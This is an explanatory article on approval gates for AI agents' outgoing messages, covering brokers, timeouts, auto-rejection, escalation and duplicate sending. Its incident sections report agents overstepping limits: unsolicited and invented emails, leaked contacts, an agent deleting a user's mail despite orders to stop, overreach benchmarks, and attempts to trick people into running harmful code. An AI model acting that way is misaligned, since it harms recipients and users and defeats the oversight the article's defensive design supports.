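# Human approval of messages sent by AI agents: holding, timeouts, automatic rejection and credential brokers

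## What it means to hold an agent's message for approval

Holding a message for approval is a safeguard on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. When an agent writes an email, chat post or public comment, the system holds it at an approval gate, an enforced stop, until a person or a rule releases it. If nobody answers within a set time, the system rejects the message. In a fuller version of the design, the agent also lacks the passwords it would need to send messages directly. Offices have long used similar checks on people. For example, a bank requires a second signature on a large payment, and an editor approves a reporter's copy. Here the check applies to software that can write hundreds of messages a day and takes instructions in ordinary language.

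Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent as a text generator connected to another program, so that its text becomes a command before any user has looked at it.

An AI agent sends a message through a tool call. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the inputs it needs. A tool for sending email, for example, needs a recipient, a subject and a body. When the model outputs a request in the right form, the program around the model (the harness) runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. Because the model only writes the request and ordinary software carries it out, a developer can add an approval step between the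 request and its execution.

An outbound message is anything an agent sends that someone outside its workspace can receive, including a web form but not a note saved in the agent's own folder. Sending one usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or access token that the outside service accepts as proof of permission. In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own program holds the credentials, such as a mailbox password. It is safer to give them to a broker, a separate program that contacts outside services on the agent's behalf. The agent must not be able to read or alter the broker, because it would then in effect hold the credentials itself.

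### One email from draft to log

A small firm might have one shared mailbox for orders, complaints and invoices, from which its agent writes 400 messages a day, including at night and on weekends. One employee approves the messages on weekdays from 9 to 17, which covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. Nobody is available to approve messages for 16 hours between one working day and the next, or for 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. If she had to read all 400 messages in a working day, she would have 72 seconds for each, assuming she took no lunch and had no other duties.

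A customer writes that her parcel arrived broken. An AI agent looks up the order and drafts a reply promising an £85 refund.

1. The agent proposes. The model outputs a tool call with the customer's address, a subject and the text, and the harness passes it to the broker. Nothing has left the firm.
2. The policy decides. The policy is the set of rules by which the broker sends, refuses or holds a message. This firm's policy might let delivery notices go straight out, refuse any email to more than fifty people, and hold anything that promises money. The refund falls under the last rule.
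3. The broker holds the message. It stores the text and the address, starts a clock, and tells the agent that the message is pending.
4. The approver answers, or the timeout passes. The employee reads the held message and approves or rejects it. The timeout is the longest time the message may wait for her, say two hours. If she has not answered by 16:10, the system rejects the message without her, which is auto-rejection. Had the complaint come in at 21:00, auto-rejection would have been the only possible outcome.
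5. The broker sends. After an approval, the broker uses the mailbox credential to pass the stored message to the mail service.
6. The log records. The entry covers the agent's request, the rule that applied, the answer, its time and author, and the text that went out. Rejected and expired messages get entries as well.

At some firms, an automated reviewer (a model or classifier) replaces the human approver at the fourth step. The rest of the path stays the same.

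### Why messages differ from most agent actions

An owner can undo much of what an agent does, for example by reverting a bad code edit or restoring a lost file from a backup. But a sender can't retrieve an email once it is in someone else's mailbox. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled irreversible, and its example was an email to a customer. The "undo send" button in some mail programs works because the program waits some seconds before sending, so it is a short hold with a timeout that sends the message instead of rejecting it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day, also treats sending or publishing information as its own category of consequence, alongside spending money, deleting things and reading private data.

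Agents also send messages to people who never agreed to receive them. On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, was furious to receive an effusive thank-you email from an AI agent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, traced the email to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. Sage had given its agents email accounts and, for that day, the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Weeks earlier, agents in the same project had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in a fortnight. Most contained errors or inventions, and the agents had made up most of the addresses. Willison objects less to the errors, which he expects, than to the agents emailing strangers without human review. That seems the better complaint, since a flawless email would have annoyed Pike just as much. Tom's Guide's *This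 isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports that agents are sending researchers unsolicited emails about the agents' own consciousness, and the writer of AI Weirdness once received six agent emails within a minute.

A message can also leak private data. A reporter at Semafor got a pitch for a networking event from an agent called Gaskell and asked which other journalists it had approached. The agent declined, calling its media list confidential. But when the reporter asked for the raw logs of its actions, it sent the names of other reporters and parts of their correspondence. An approver who read each message before it was sent might have noticed the names, but only if she knew they were private.

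Finally, recipients attribute an agent's message to the person or firm it represents. Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to several reporters, an embarrassment for the student who ran the project. In the invented firm, the customer who reads about an £85 refund will take it as the firm's promise. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, found agents repeatedly misrepresenting human intent and authority. According to SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, a consumer product, the personal assistant Instinct, sent an email on a user's behalf without prior consent. The evidence for this incident is thin, because SC Media was relaying a TechCrunch article, the only report listed by the AI Incident Database, which dates the incident to 21 August 2026.

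### An instruction is not a gate

Many people who run agents already tell them to wait for permission. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did so and still lost a good deal of email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it spread quickly after its release in November 2025. Yue asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began to trash and archive hundreds of emails. Screenshots reposted by Willison show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and ordering it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03, while the commands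 kept running. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

Yue blames compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that a language model can take in only so much text at once, and that when a long session fills this space (the context window), the agent's program compresses the earlier text to make room. Her inbox was big enough to trigger the compression, and she says her instruction was lost in it. She also wondered whether she had missed a "be proactive" line when she earlier deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files. The agent later replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", but this is weak evidence about the cause, because she had just restated the rule in her question. The agent also said it had written the rule into its memory file, which is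 another instruction of the kind that had failed.

Yue lost mail to deletion, so she needed a gate on deletion; one on outbound messages would not have helped her. But her rule had a weakness that also applies to rules about sending messages. It existed only as text in the model's input, and it could work only while the text stayed there and the model's output followed it. A gate is part of the software that carries out tool calls. If compaction removed every mention of refunds from the context of the invented firm's agent, the broker would still stop the agent's next refund email, because it checks the message against the policy without using the agent's context. AI Village's operators responded to the Pike affair with an instruction, changing the prompt to tell the agents not to send unsolicited email.

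In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents behave when only an instruction restrains them. They developed 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what a user had asked for. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as finishing, and which actions lie outside the request. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts a reply there from the user's account, including sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix. The researchers tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the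 worst.

Capability did not prevent overstepping, which occurred in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task. More reasoning lowered the overall rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%. Agents also overstepped without an attacker. On matched pairs of tasks, they did so more often under ordinary job pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a filter that detects only attacks would miss much of the overstepping.

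The test's tasks are based on known failures and put some pressure on the agent to overstep, so the true rate in ordinary office work could be far lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorized. Multiplying the firm's 400 messages by 0.192 would be unreliable for the same reason. The test can also undercount, since its judges looked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task.

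An approval gate removes an agent's choice of whether to ask the user. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. The difference remains after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it is still a correlation, and whatever makes an agent cautious may lead it both to ask and to stay within scope. Agents asked in only 31.8% of runs, from 8.3% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. The simulated user was scripted to refuse every out-of-scope proposal, so the agents that overstepped in the 14.0% of runs could have gotten a refusal by proposing the action first.

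Showing an agent the rule helps less than one might hope. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients over long tasks, and gives them a playbook on when they must get consent. Agents read the playbook in 76% of runs. When rates are calculated for each of nine models and then averaged, 29% of runs in which the agent read the playbook still had a permission incident, compared with 39% of runs in which it did not. Some agents sent appointment details before the clinic had confirmed them. Others submitted a records release before establishing what the patient would let them share, and with whom. In runs that reached every required outcome, the median first incident came 42% of the way through, so haste near the end does not explain these failures.

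The *Incident Report* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including attempts to use messages to trick real people into running harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

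## How a held message waits, resumes and is sent once

At 14:10 the £85 refund email reaches the broker, which creates a record with a status field. The gate is a state machine that defines the states a message can be in, the changes allowed from each state, and which component may make each change.

| Current state | Next state | Who or what may make the change |
|---|---|---|
| none | submitted | the agent, through its harness |
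| submitted | allowed, denied or held | the policy, which the broker runs |
| held | approved, edited or rejected | the approver, through an approval page |
| held | expired | the broker's clock |
| held | withdrawn | the agent or its operator |
| edited | submitted | the broker, which treats the new text as a new message |
| approved | allowed, denied or held again | the policy, on a second check |
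| allowed | sent or failed | the broker |

The agent can only submit or withdraw a message. The record has to be stored where the agent can't write, because an agent that could mark its own message "approved" could bypass human approval. A denied, rejected, expired or withdrawn message is never reopened. To try again, the agent has to submit a new message, which gets its own record and timeout.

Suppose the employee clicks Approve just as the hold expires at 16:10. If the approval page and the timer both read the status as "held" and then each write their own result, the firm could send a message that its log lists as expired. To prevent this, the broker checks that the status is still "held" and changes it in one indivisible step, so whichever change comes second fails. A decision can also be applied to the wrong message. Temporal, a company whose software runs long processes, has a sample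 called *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* in which each decision carries a request number. The workflow ignores any decision whose number differs from the one it is waiting for, so a late answer about one email can't release the next.

### Stopping for the answer or taking a ticket

The simplest agent waits until an approver decides. *Require human approval for agent tool calls*, the guide to a gateway sold by the company Permit, describes a tool call that stays open during this wait and then returns either the tool's result or an error. The developer doesn't have to change the agent, because a call awaiting approval behaves like a call to a slow tool. Since the agent does nothing while it waits, it can't act on a wrong guess about the outcome.

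But the wait depends on an open connection. If the agent's program disconnects, Permit's gateway cancels the request. The default limit is five minutes, and an approver can extend it to an hour at most, which is shorter than the firm's two-hour timeout. With Permit's identity checks on, an agent's registration lasts 60 seconds by default, so after a longer wait the approved call runs but the agent's next call fails until it registers again. The agent also can't do other work while it waits. The firm's agent writes a message every 3.6 minutes on average, so if it handled them one at a time, a two-hour wait would delay about 33 others.

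Alternatively, the broker can immediately return a ticket number for the pending message, and the agent carries on. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, for example, submitting an expense claim for approval returns a workflow number. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a similar pattern for agents on its AgentCore hosting service, where the agent acknowledges the request and the user checks back later. AWS warns that an agent that blocks while waiting there can stop answering health checks, and the service ends the session after 15 minutes without a reply.

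With a ticket, the model has to keep working while the message has neither been sent nor failed. It might mark the complaint as resolved before the email is sent, or lose the ticket number when its context is compressed and submit the email again. The firm can reduce both risks by having the broker return the existing ticket when the same message arrives twice, and having the order system block a complaint from being closed while its ticket is pending. A ticket is the only practical choice for waits of hours. When the user is at the keyboard, stopping to wait is simpler and less can go wrong.

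### Surviving a restart

During the two-hour wait, the broker may crash or the firm may install an update. If the held message is stored only in the program's memory, it will be lost, and nothing will be sent when the employee clicks Approve at 15:58.

The broker writes the message, its status and its deadline to permanent storage before it notifies anyone. If it crashes before the notification goes out, it finds the held message when it restarts and can notify the employee late. If it notified her first, a crash could leave her with a link to a message that no longer exists. The deadline should be stored as a time of day, such as 16:10, because a two-hour countdown restarted at 15:30 would run until 17:30.

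Several products have durable waiting built in. Temporal's timers survive disruptions, and a workflow uses no computing resources while it waits. Cloudflare's `waitForApproval` function can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls tools, and the runtime pauses it before a call that needs approval. After the approval, the runtime restarts the program from the top, fills in the results of completed calls from a stored log, makes the approved call, and continues. Without the log, a program that had sent a delivery notice before pausing at the refund email would send the notice twice.

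### One implementation from start to finish

Step Functions is Amazon's cloud service for running a process as a series of states. AWS's *Deploying a workflow that waits for human approval in Step Functions* includes a complete sample, which works as follows.

1. The workflow enters a waiting state. Step Functions generates a task token, a random string that identifies this one wait, and passes it to a small notification program.
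2. The notification program builds two web links, one to approve and one to reject, puts the token in both, and emails them to the approver. The workflow pauses.
3. The approver clicks a link. A second small program reads the choice and the token from it.
4. That program returns the token to Step Functions with the text of the answer. It uses a command called `SendTaskSuccess` for rejections too, because the task was to get an answer and it now has one.
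5. A branching state compares the text and moves to an "approved" or a "rejected" state. It has no branch for any other text, so a garbled answer can't lead to approval.

Both final states in the sample are empty. The firm would fill them in roughly like this:

```
HOLD:
    save(message, status = "held", deadline = now + 2 hours)
    notify_approver(message.id, token)
    pause until SendTaskSuccess(token, answer)
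        if the deadline passes first: go to EXPIRED

BRANCH:
    if answer is "approved": go to RECHECK
    if answer is "rejected": go to REJECTED

RECHECK:                      (the firm's addition)
    run the policy on the message and the current facts
    if allowed: go to SEND
    if denied:  go to DENIED
    if held:    go to HOLD
```

Without a time limit, the workflow would wait for up to a year, according to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*. The sample gives the whole workflow one hour. AWS's security guidance instead puts the limit on the waiting state, so that when time runs out the workflow can move to another state, usually one that blocks the action or alerts a second reviewer. A program collecting the answer can signal that it is still running, but according to AWS's *send_task_heartbeat*, these signals never extend the total limit. AWS's *SendTaskSuccess*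 states that the service returns an error when the token has expired or the task has closed, so a late click or a second click on the same link fails.

The sample teaches the mechanism well, but a firm shouldn't deploy it unchanged. Its approval link requires no sign-in and takes effect when opened, so a mail filter checking links for viruses could trigger it. The stored answer lists the address that the developer entered at setup, regardless of who clicked. The approval email gives only the name of the workflow run, so the employee would be approving a refund she hadn't read. Both programs also write the token to their logs, where anyone with log access could copy it. In a real gate, the link should open a page that requires sign-in and shows the message and the buttons. In AWS's security guidance, a separate approval application returns the token for the reviewer, using credentials that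 the reviewer never handles. The agent should have neither the token nor permission to return it.

### Approval on another device

An existing standard, known as CIBA, covers the sign-in and the prompt on the approver's phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines how a program can ask for a person's consent on a different device from the one where the request began. Its examples are a bank teller who needs to identify a customer and a shopper who authorizes a payment at a till by phone. In the firm's case, the broker would make the request, and an identity provider, the service that checks who staff are when they sign in, would contact the employee's phone.

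The broker names the employee in its request. The provider replies at once with a request identifier, which must be too random to guess, and the number of seconds until it expires. In the specification's example, the identifier lasts 120 seconds, though the broker can ask for a different period. Meanwhile, the provider sends a prompt to the phone, checks who is holding it and asks for consent.

The broker learns the result in one of three ways, chosen when the firm registers it with the provider:

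- **Poll.** The broker keeps asking. The provider answers that the request is pending, denied or expired, tells the broker to slow down, or returns an access token, which is a credential. The default interval is five seconds, so a two-hour wait could take 1,440 requests. If the provider holds each request open for 30 seconds before answering, 240 are enough.
- **Ping.** The provider notifies the broker once the employee has answered, and the broker then fetches the result.
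- **Push.** The provider sends the result itself, including the access token, to a web address that the broker has registered.

Notifications reduce traffic, but the broker must still track when each request expires. In ping mode the provider doesn't have to report that a request has expired, because the broker already knows the expiry time. The report is also optional in push mode, so a broker that waited for one could wait forever. Once the broker has exchanged an identifier for a token, the identifier stops working, so one consent can't produce a second token.

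CIBA handles only part of this process. Approval produces a credential, which is a reason for the broker, not the agent, to make the request. The token grants a general kind of access and isn't tied to the wording of one email. The standard allows a "binding message", which appears on both devices so that the person can match them, but recommends keeping it short, like a transaction code. The broker still has to record which held message each identifier belongs to and show the employee the full text somewhere else.

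### Checking the policy again after approval

The employee approves the refund at 15:58. Since 14:10, a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone, the firm may have reached its daily refund limit, or the owner may have blocked the agent. Permit's gateway checks the call before holding it and runs it when someone approves it. The gateway cancels a waiting request if someone blocks the agent, but its guide doesn't describe a second check that would detect the phone refund or that the daily limit had been reached.

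*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company that makes the system of that name, proposes a stricter rule. The policy is a function, Eval(A, P, S), of the action A, the current rules P and the system's current state S. It returns permit, defer or deny, and the action runs only on a permit. At 14:10 the function returns defer. When the employee approves, the system adds her approval to S and evaluates the function again. In Fatmi's worked example, the policy first defers an email, then denies it if the rules have tightened or the state has changed.

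Under this rule, the employee must approve a message before it is sent, but the second check can still stop it. Her approval page therefore has to show her when that happens, or she will assume that the customer has received the message. The policy also needs a rule that takes her approval into account, or the second check would hold the message again.

The check catches only changes that S contains, and Fatmi advises against querying other systems during the evaluation so that the same inputs always give the same result. If nobody has copied the phone refund into S by 15:58, the email passes. Loading the customer's refund history just before the second check is therefore as important for the firm as the check itself.

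A permit can also go stale. Fatmi lets it have an expiry time, after which the policy must run again, and lets an operator revoke it before use. This makes the gap between checking and acting much shorter, though he claims it avoids the gap altogether. His prototype took a median of 2.24 milliseconds to reach and record a decision on one machine, so a message sent immediately is exposed to changes for a moment instead of nearly two hours.

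### When the mail service's reply never arrives

The second check passes, and the broker hands the email to the mail service. The service accepts it, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the broker. The broker times out after 30 seconds, just as it would have if the email had never reached the service.

| | The service had accepted the email | The email never reached the service |
|---|---|---|
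| The broker tries again | customer gets two emails | customer gets one |
| The broker gives up | customer gets one | customer gets none |

A crash causes the same problem. If the broker stops after the service has accepted the email but before recording "sent", the message is still marked "allowed" when the broker restarts. The broker should therefore record "sending" before each attempt, so that it can distinguish messages it never tried to send from those that may have been sent. A log of completed calls doesn't help here, because the broker never received the reply it would have logged.

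If the mail service supports idempotency keys, the broker can retry without knowing whether the service accepted the first attempt, and the customer still gets only one email. The key is a random label that the broker creates once for the approved message and includes with every attempt. The service stores each key it receives. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result and sends nothing.

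For the key to prevent duplicates, the broker must save it before the first attempt. Otherwise, the broker would create a new key after a crash, and the service would treat the retry as a new message. The service must record the key and accept the message in one step, so that it can't accept two attempts that arrive together. It will probably delete keys after a while, and the broker must stop retrying before then. The key prevents duplicates only between the broker and the mail service. The service can also lose a reply from the customer's mail server when it passes the email on, so the customer may still receive the email twice.

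Without a key, the broker can search the mailbox's sent folder for an identifier that it put in the email. Finding the identifier shows that the email was sent, but failing to find it is inconclusive because the email may still be in a queue. The broker then has to risk either sending the email twice or not sending it at all. I would retry a refund email, because a customer with a broken parcel is worse off with no answer than with two identical promises of £85. For a notice to thousands of people, or a public post, it is better to mark the result "unknown" and ask an employee to look. The refund payment is a separate action and needs its own key to prevent the customer from being paid twice.

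An agent can also cause duplicates by submitting the same message more than once. Fatmi's system, Faramesh, puts each action in a standard form and computes a digest of it, so the same email with its fields in a different order gets the same digest. By default, it executes only one action per digest. In Fatmi's test, 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one request, and the request never ran twice. The test used simulated tools on a single workstation, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a real mail service's reply is lost. Faramesh's log records only decisions, by design, so the firm would need its own record of what it tried to send.

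A digest matches only identical content. If the agent loses its ticket and rewrites the refund email in slightly different words, the digest changes and the employee finds two requests in her queue. A customer who places the same order twice may be due two identical confirmations, but the gate would stop the second unless the policy allows repeats. The firm can handle both cases by matching messages on order number and purpose, for instance by allowing one refund promise per order.

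## Timeouts and automatic rejection

If the employee hasn't answered by 16:10, the broker must reject the refund email, send it, pass it to someone else or keep waiting.

Automatic rejection means that nothing leaves the firm without permission, and the agent can submit the email again later. But the customer gets no reply, even if the email was good, and staff may lose patience if good messages keep being rejected. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft design for a broker, lists this pressure as a threat in its own right because it leads organizations to create undocumented ways around the safeguard.

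Sending a message when the timeout expires without an answer keeps replies prompt and saves the employee a click whenever she would have approved. But it also treats her absence as consent, so while she is away, which is most of the week, the approval step would delay harmful messages without stopping any.

Passing the held email to a second person keeps the decision with a human, provided that person is available and knows enough to judge it. Hartman wants requests to go first to the agent's owner or the responsible team, who know what the agent is for and how it normally behaves. A manager who gets the request afterwards may know less. The manager may not answer either, so the firm still has to decide what happens to the email if nobody responds.

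A blog post with no publication date can wait indefinitely for approval. Holding most other messages indefinitely fills the queue with items that nobody will ever read, and an approver who does work through it may release one that is long out of date. An engineer at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, counted 584,975 messages on its mailing-list server that moderators had neither posted nor discarded, enough to make an administrative script hang.

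### Rejection as the fail-safe default

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder published eight principles for designing secure systems, which Massacci reprints and questions in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to deny access unless someone has explicitly permitted it. Silence isn't explicit permission, so under this principle the broker rejects the email if the employee doesn't answer before the timeout. It doesn't have to work out whether the employee is busy, has gone home or never got the notification.

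Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse it, which people soon notice, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the firm's notifications stop working. With auto-rejection, refund emails expire, customers complain and someone investigates. If the broker instead sent messages when the approver didn't respond, every email would go out on time, and nobody would learn that the approver had stopped seeing them.

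*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026), a design for agent software, applies the same rule to irreversible actions, including sending email. If the software asks a person for approval and gets no answer in time, it denies the action. Metere also recommends denying every such action if the operator hasn't set up anyone or anything to decide.

Massacci objects that the principle assumes a denied request leaves things in a safe state. This holds for systems that give people information, because a user whose request fails still has whatever she had before. It can fail when software controls physical things. In Lappeenranta, Finland, an attack cut a heating system's internet connection. The heaters kept rebooting to reconnect and eventually shut down, and residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand. Massacci also cites the pilots of an Ethiopian Airlines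 Boeing Max, who tried to take control from the anti-stall software shortly before it put the plane into its fatal dive. The comparison is loose because the anti-stall software wasn't a permission system, but it shows that refusing a request can be dangerous.

The same can be true of a message. If, on Friday evening, the firm's agent drafts a warning that a heater the firm sold can catch fire, rejecting the warning leaves customers using the heater. If a reply to an insurer is late, the firm may lose its claim, and submitting the reply again on Monday won't help.

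A rough calculation shows when to reject a message that nobody has reviewed before the timeout. Let p be the share of timed-out messages of a certain kind that are harmful, H the cost of sending a harmful one, and L the cost of failing to send a good one. Sending is cheaper on average only if pH is less than (1 − p)L. For replies about delivery times, with p at 1%, H at £20 and L at £2, sending costs an average of £0.20 per message and rejecting costs £1.98. For a newsletter to 3,000 customers, with p still at 1%, H at £20,000 and L at £50, sending costs £200 and rejecting costs £49.50. These figures are invented, and a real firm would find p the hardest to estimate, since nobody has read the timed-out messages.

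### Escalation and delayed sending

The calculation would probably favor sending the heater warning, but phoning someone would be better than sending a safety notice that nobody has checked. In Hartman's draft, after-hours requests go to whoever is on call, and requests that time out go to a manager or backup. The draft also says that the system denies a request on timeout, and it doesn't explain how the two rules fit together. The firm could give each person a separate time limit and reject the message when the last one runs out.

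Cloudflare's example code schedules a reminder after 4 hours and an escalation after 24. The functions that run at those times first check that the request is still waiting, so a manager doesn't get a call about a message the employee has already approved. In the example, these functions only write to the log, and the developer has to add the call or email.

Escalation differs from requiring several approvals. Microsoft's *Use mail flow rules for message approval scenarios in Exchange Online* describes a chain in which every moderator must approve an email before it goes out. Suppose two people each independently answer 95% of requests in time. If both must answer, 9.75% of messages expire. With escalation, where the second person gets only the requests the first missed, 0.25% expire. The 0.25% is optimistic, because the same holiday or phone outage can make both people unavailable.

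For low-risk messages, the firm can use a delayed send with a cancel button. The broker shows the employee the message, waits 15 minutes, and sends it unless she clicks Cancel. The delay makes the firm safer if the policy would otherwise have sent the message immediately, as with a delivery notice, because she has a chance to catch a mistake. But it weakens the protection if it replaces a hold for approval, as with a refund promise.

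If nobody is there at night to click the cancel button, the firm must either hold these messages until morning or accept that they will go out without anyone checking them. During the day, the broker should start the 15-minute countdown only after the notification service confirms delivery. Otherwise, if the service failed, messages would keep going out and the employee would be unable to cancel them.

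### How long existing systems wait

Existing systems wait from minutes to days for a response. Zap's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* documents an agent framework that automatically rejects unanswered requests. Held messages also expire in email moderation, which is much older than AI agents. Two widely used examples are Microsoft's hosted mail service, covered in *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online*, and the mailing list program GNU Mailman, covered in *How do I automatically delete held messages?*

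| System | Time limit | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Hartman's draft | 5 minutes by default | the system denies the request |
| Cloudflare's example | 7 days | the workflow reports an error and stops |
| Zap | 7 days by default | the system rejects the tool call and the agent continues |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | 2 days | the sender gets an expiration message |
| Mailman 2.1.6 and later | a number of days set for each list | Mailman discards the message |

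Hartman's five minutes could work for someone who is already at a screen, and Cloudflare's seven days is reasonable for an expense claim, but neither suits a customer with a broken parcel. Cloudflare's example also needs a correction before anyone copies it, because after seven days the code reports that it is "escalating to manager" and then stops with an error without contacting a manager.

Exchange stores a held email in a system mailbox until a moderator approves or rejects it, or until it expires. The limit is two days, but the job that processes expired messages runs only every seven days. An email can expire at any time between two and nine days, or after 5.5 days on average if emails arrive evenly. An answer to Chandrika (2018) in the Microsoft forum thread *manager approval* explains how an administrator can change the limit.

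Mailman can also keep a held message past its time limit, because its cleanup job runs once a day, at 08:00 by default. With a one-day limit, an email held at 09:00 on Monday would be 23 hours old at Tuesday's run, so Mailman would discard it on Wednesday, after 47 hours. A limit of 0 turns off automatic discarding, according to the description quoted in Grossmeier's *Expose Mailman's "max_days_to_hold" option for mailing lists*. In the newer Mailman 3, the task runner clears expired requests once an hour by default, according to Mailman's *The Task runner*. Sapiro (2025) submitted code that adds the limit on held messages to the task runner, in *Implement max_days_to_hold in task runner*.

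When a reviewer clicks to approve an agent's message, the broker should compare the current time with the stored deadline. If the deadline has passed, the broker should refuse the approval, even if no cleanup job has marked the message as expired yet.

### What a short timeout costs

Suppose the policy holds 40 of the agent's 400 daily messages, and the employee takes 20 minutes on average to answer while she is at work. Suppose also that her answer times are exponential, which means she is equally likely to answer in the next minute however long the message has waited. The share of held messages still unanswered after T minutes is then exp(−T/20).

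| Timeout | Share expiring | Messages expiring out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 77.9% | 31 |
| 10 minutes | 60.7% | 24 |
| 20 minutes | 36.8% | 15 |
| 60 minutes | 5.0% | 2 |
| 120 minutes | 0.25% | 0.1 |

A five-minute timeout would reject about three quarters of the held messages before the employee got to them. With the firm's two-hour timeout, one message would expire about every ten days. To let only a share q of messages expire, the firm needs a timeout of 20 × ln(1/q) minutes, which is 92 minutes for 1%.

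Real answer times probably vary more than this, because people are sometimes in meetings or at lunch. Suppose the employee takes an average of 10 minutes to answer 90% of messages and 110 minutes to answer the other 10%, with answer times in each group following an exponential distribution. Her overall average is still 20 minutes, but 3.4% of messages expire after two hours, or 1.3 a day instead of 0.1. A firm that knows only the average can therefore underestimate the number of expired messages by a factor of 13. It should record how long each answer takes and base the timeout on the slow answers.

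### Nights, weekends and a working-hours clock

The formula is wrong for a refund email held at 18:00. It gives a 0.25% chance of expiry within two hours, but the email is certain to expire at 20:00 because the employee left at 17:00 and won't be back until 9:00.

The same is true of any message held between 17:00 and 7:00 on a weeknight, or between Friday at 17:00 and Monday at 7:00. Those periods add up to 118 of the week's 168 hours. If held messages arrive evenly around the clock, 70% of them, or about 28 a day, expire before the employee could read them, so answering faster wouldn't prevent those rejections.

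A working-hours clock counts only the time when an approver is on duty. Under this clock, the email held at 18:00 on Tuesday expires at 11:00 on Wednesday, after two working hours. One held at 16:10 uses 50 minutes on Tuesday and the remaining 70 on Wednesday, so it expires at 10:10. The broker can calculate the deadline from a staff calendar when it first holds the message, but it has to recalculate if an approver calls in sick.

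This clock creates a new problem at 9:00 on Monday, when the two-hour limit starts for all of the roughly 107 messages that built up over the 64-hour weekend. If the employee spends two minutes on each, she can deal with 60 by 11:00, when the other 47 expire. The firm could give weekend messages a longer limit or have a second person help on Mondays.

Some messages also become useless while the clock is stopped outside working hours. "Your parcel will arrive today" is wrong by the next morning. A message like this needs a second deadline, the latest time it would still make sense to send it, and the broker should apply whichever deadline comes first. If the second deadline falls before anyone is back at work, the broker can contact the person on call or reject the message immediately. Zap's recommended 24-hour limit for approval during business hours doesn't solve the weekend problem, because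 a request made at 18:00 on Friday would expire at 18:00 on Saturday.

### How long an approval stays valid

The employee's approval of a message should have a separate time limit. Suppose she approves the refund email at 15:58, but the mail service is down until 20:00. By then a colleague may have sent a replacement parcel instead. If her approval is valid for 15 minutes, the broker holds the email again at 16:13 and asks her to reconsider it.

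How long a request can wait depends on how quickly people answer, while how long an approval stays valid depends on how quickly the facts change. If the firm used a single two-hour clock for both limits, an approval at 14:12 would remain usable for nearly two hours, and one at 16:09 for only a minute.

Hartman's draft sets separate time limits for the approval and the credential. A person has five minutes by default to answer, and the system creates a temporary credential only after approval. In the draft's example, that credential lasts 60 seconds and the agent can't renew it. If the system had created a 60-second credential when the refund email arrived at 14:10, it would have expired long before the employee gave approval.

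### Late clicks and outages

If the employee clicks Approve just as the timer fires, the broker's indivisible status check ensures that only one result counts. Everyone must also be notified of the same result. Microsoft's *Expiry notification is sent to moderator and sender* describes a fault in Exchange Server 2019 in which people got notices that messages had not been approved, although moderators had approved them and the server had delivered them. Microsoft's *Moderated messages are marked as expired after they are approved or rejected* reports a similar fault. Whatever the cause, a sender who believes such a notice may send the message again.

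The broker should therefore base its notifications on the final status in the record, not on the timer firing. If the employee clicks too late, her page should say that the email expired and was not sent, and it could let her ask the agent to resubmit it. To make late clicks less common, the page can show a deadline one minute earlier than the one the broker enforces.

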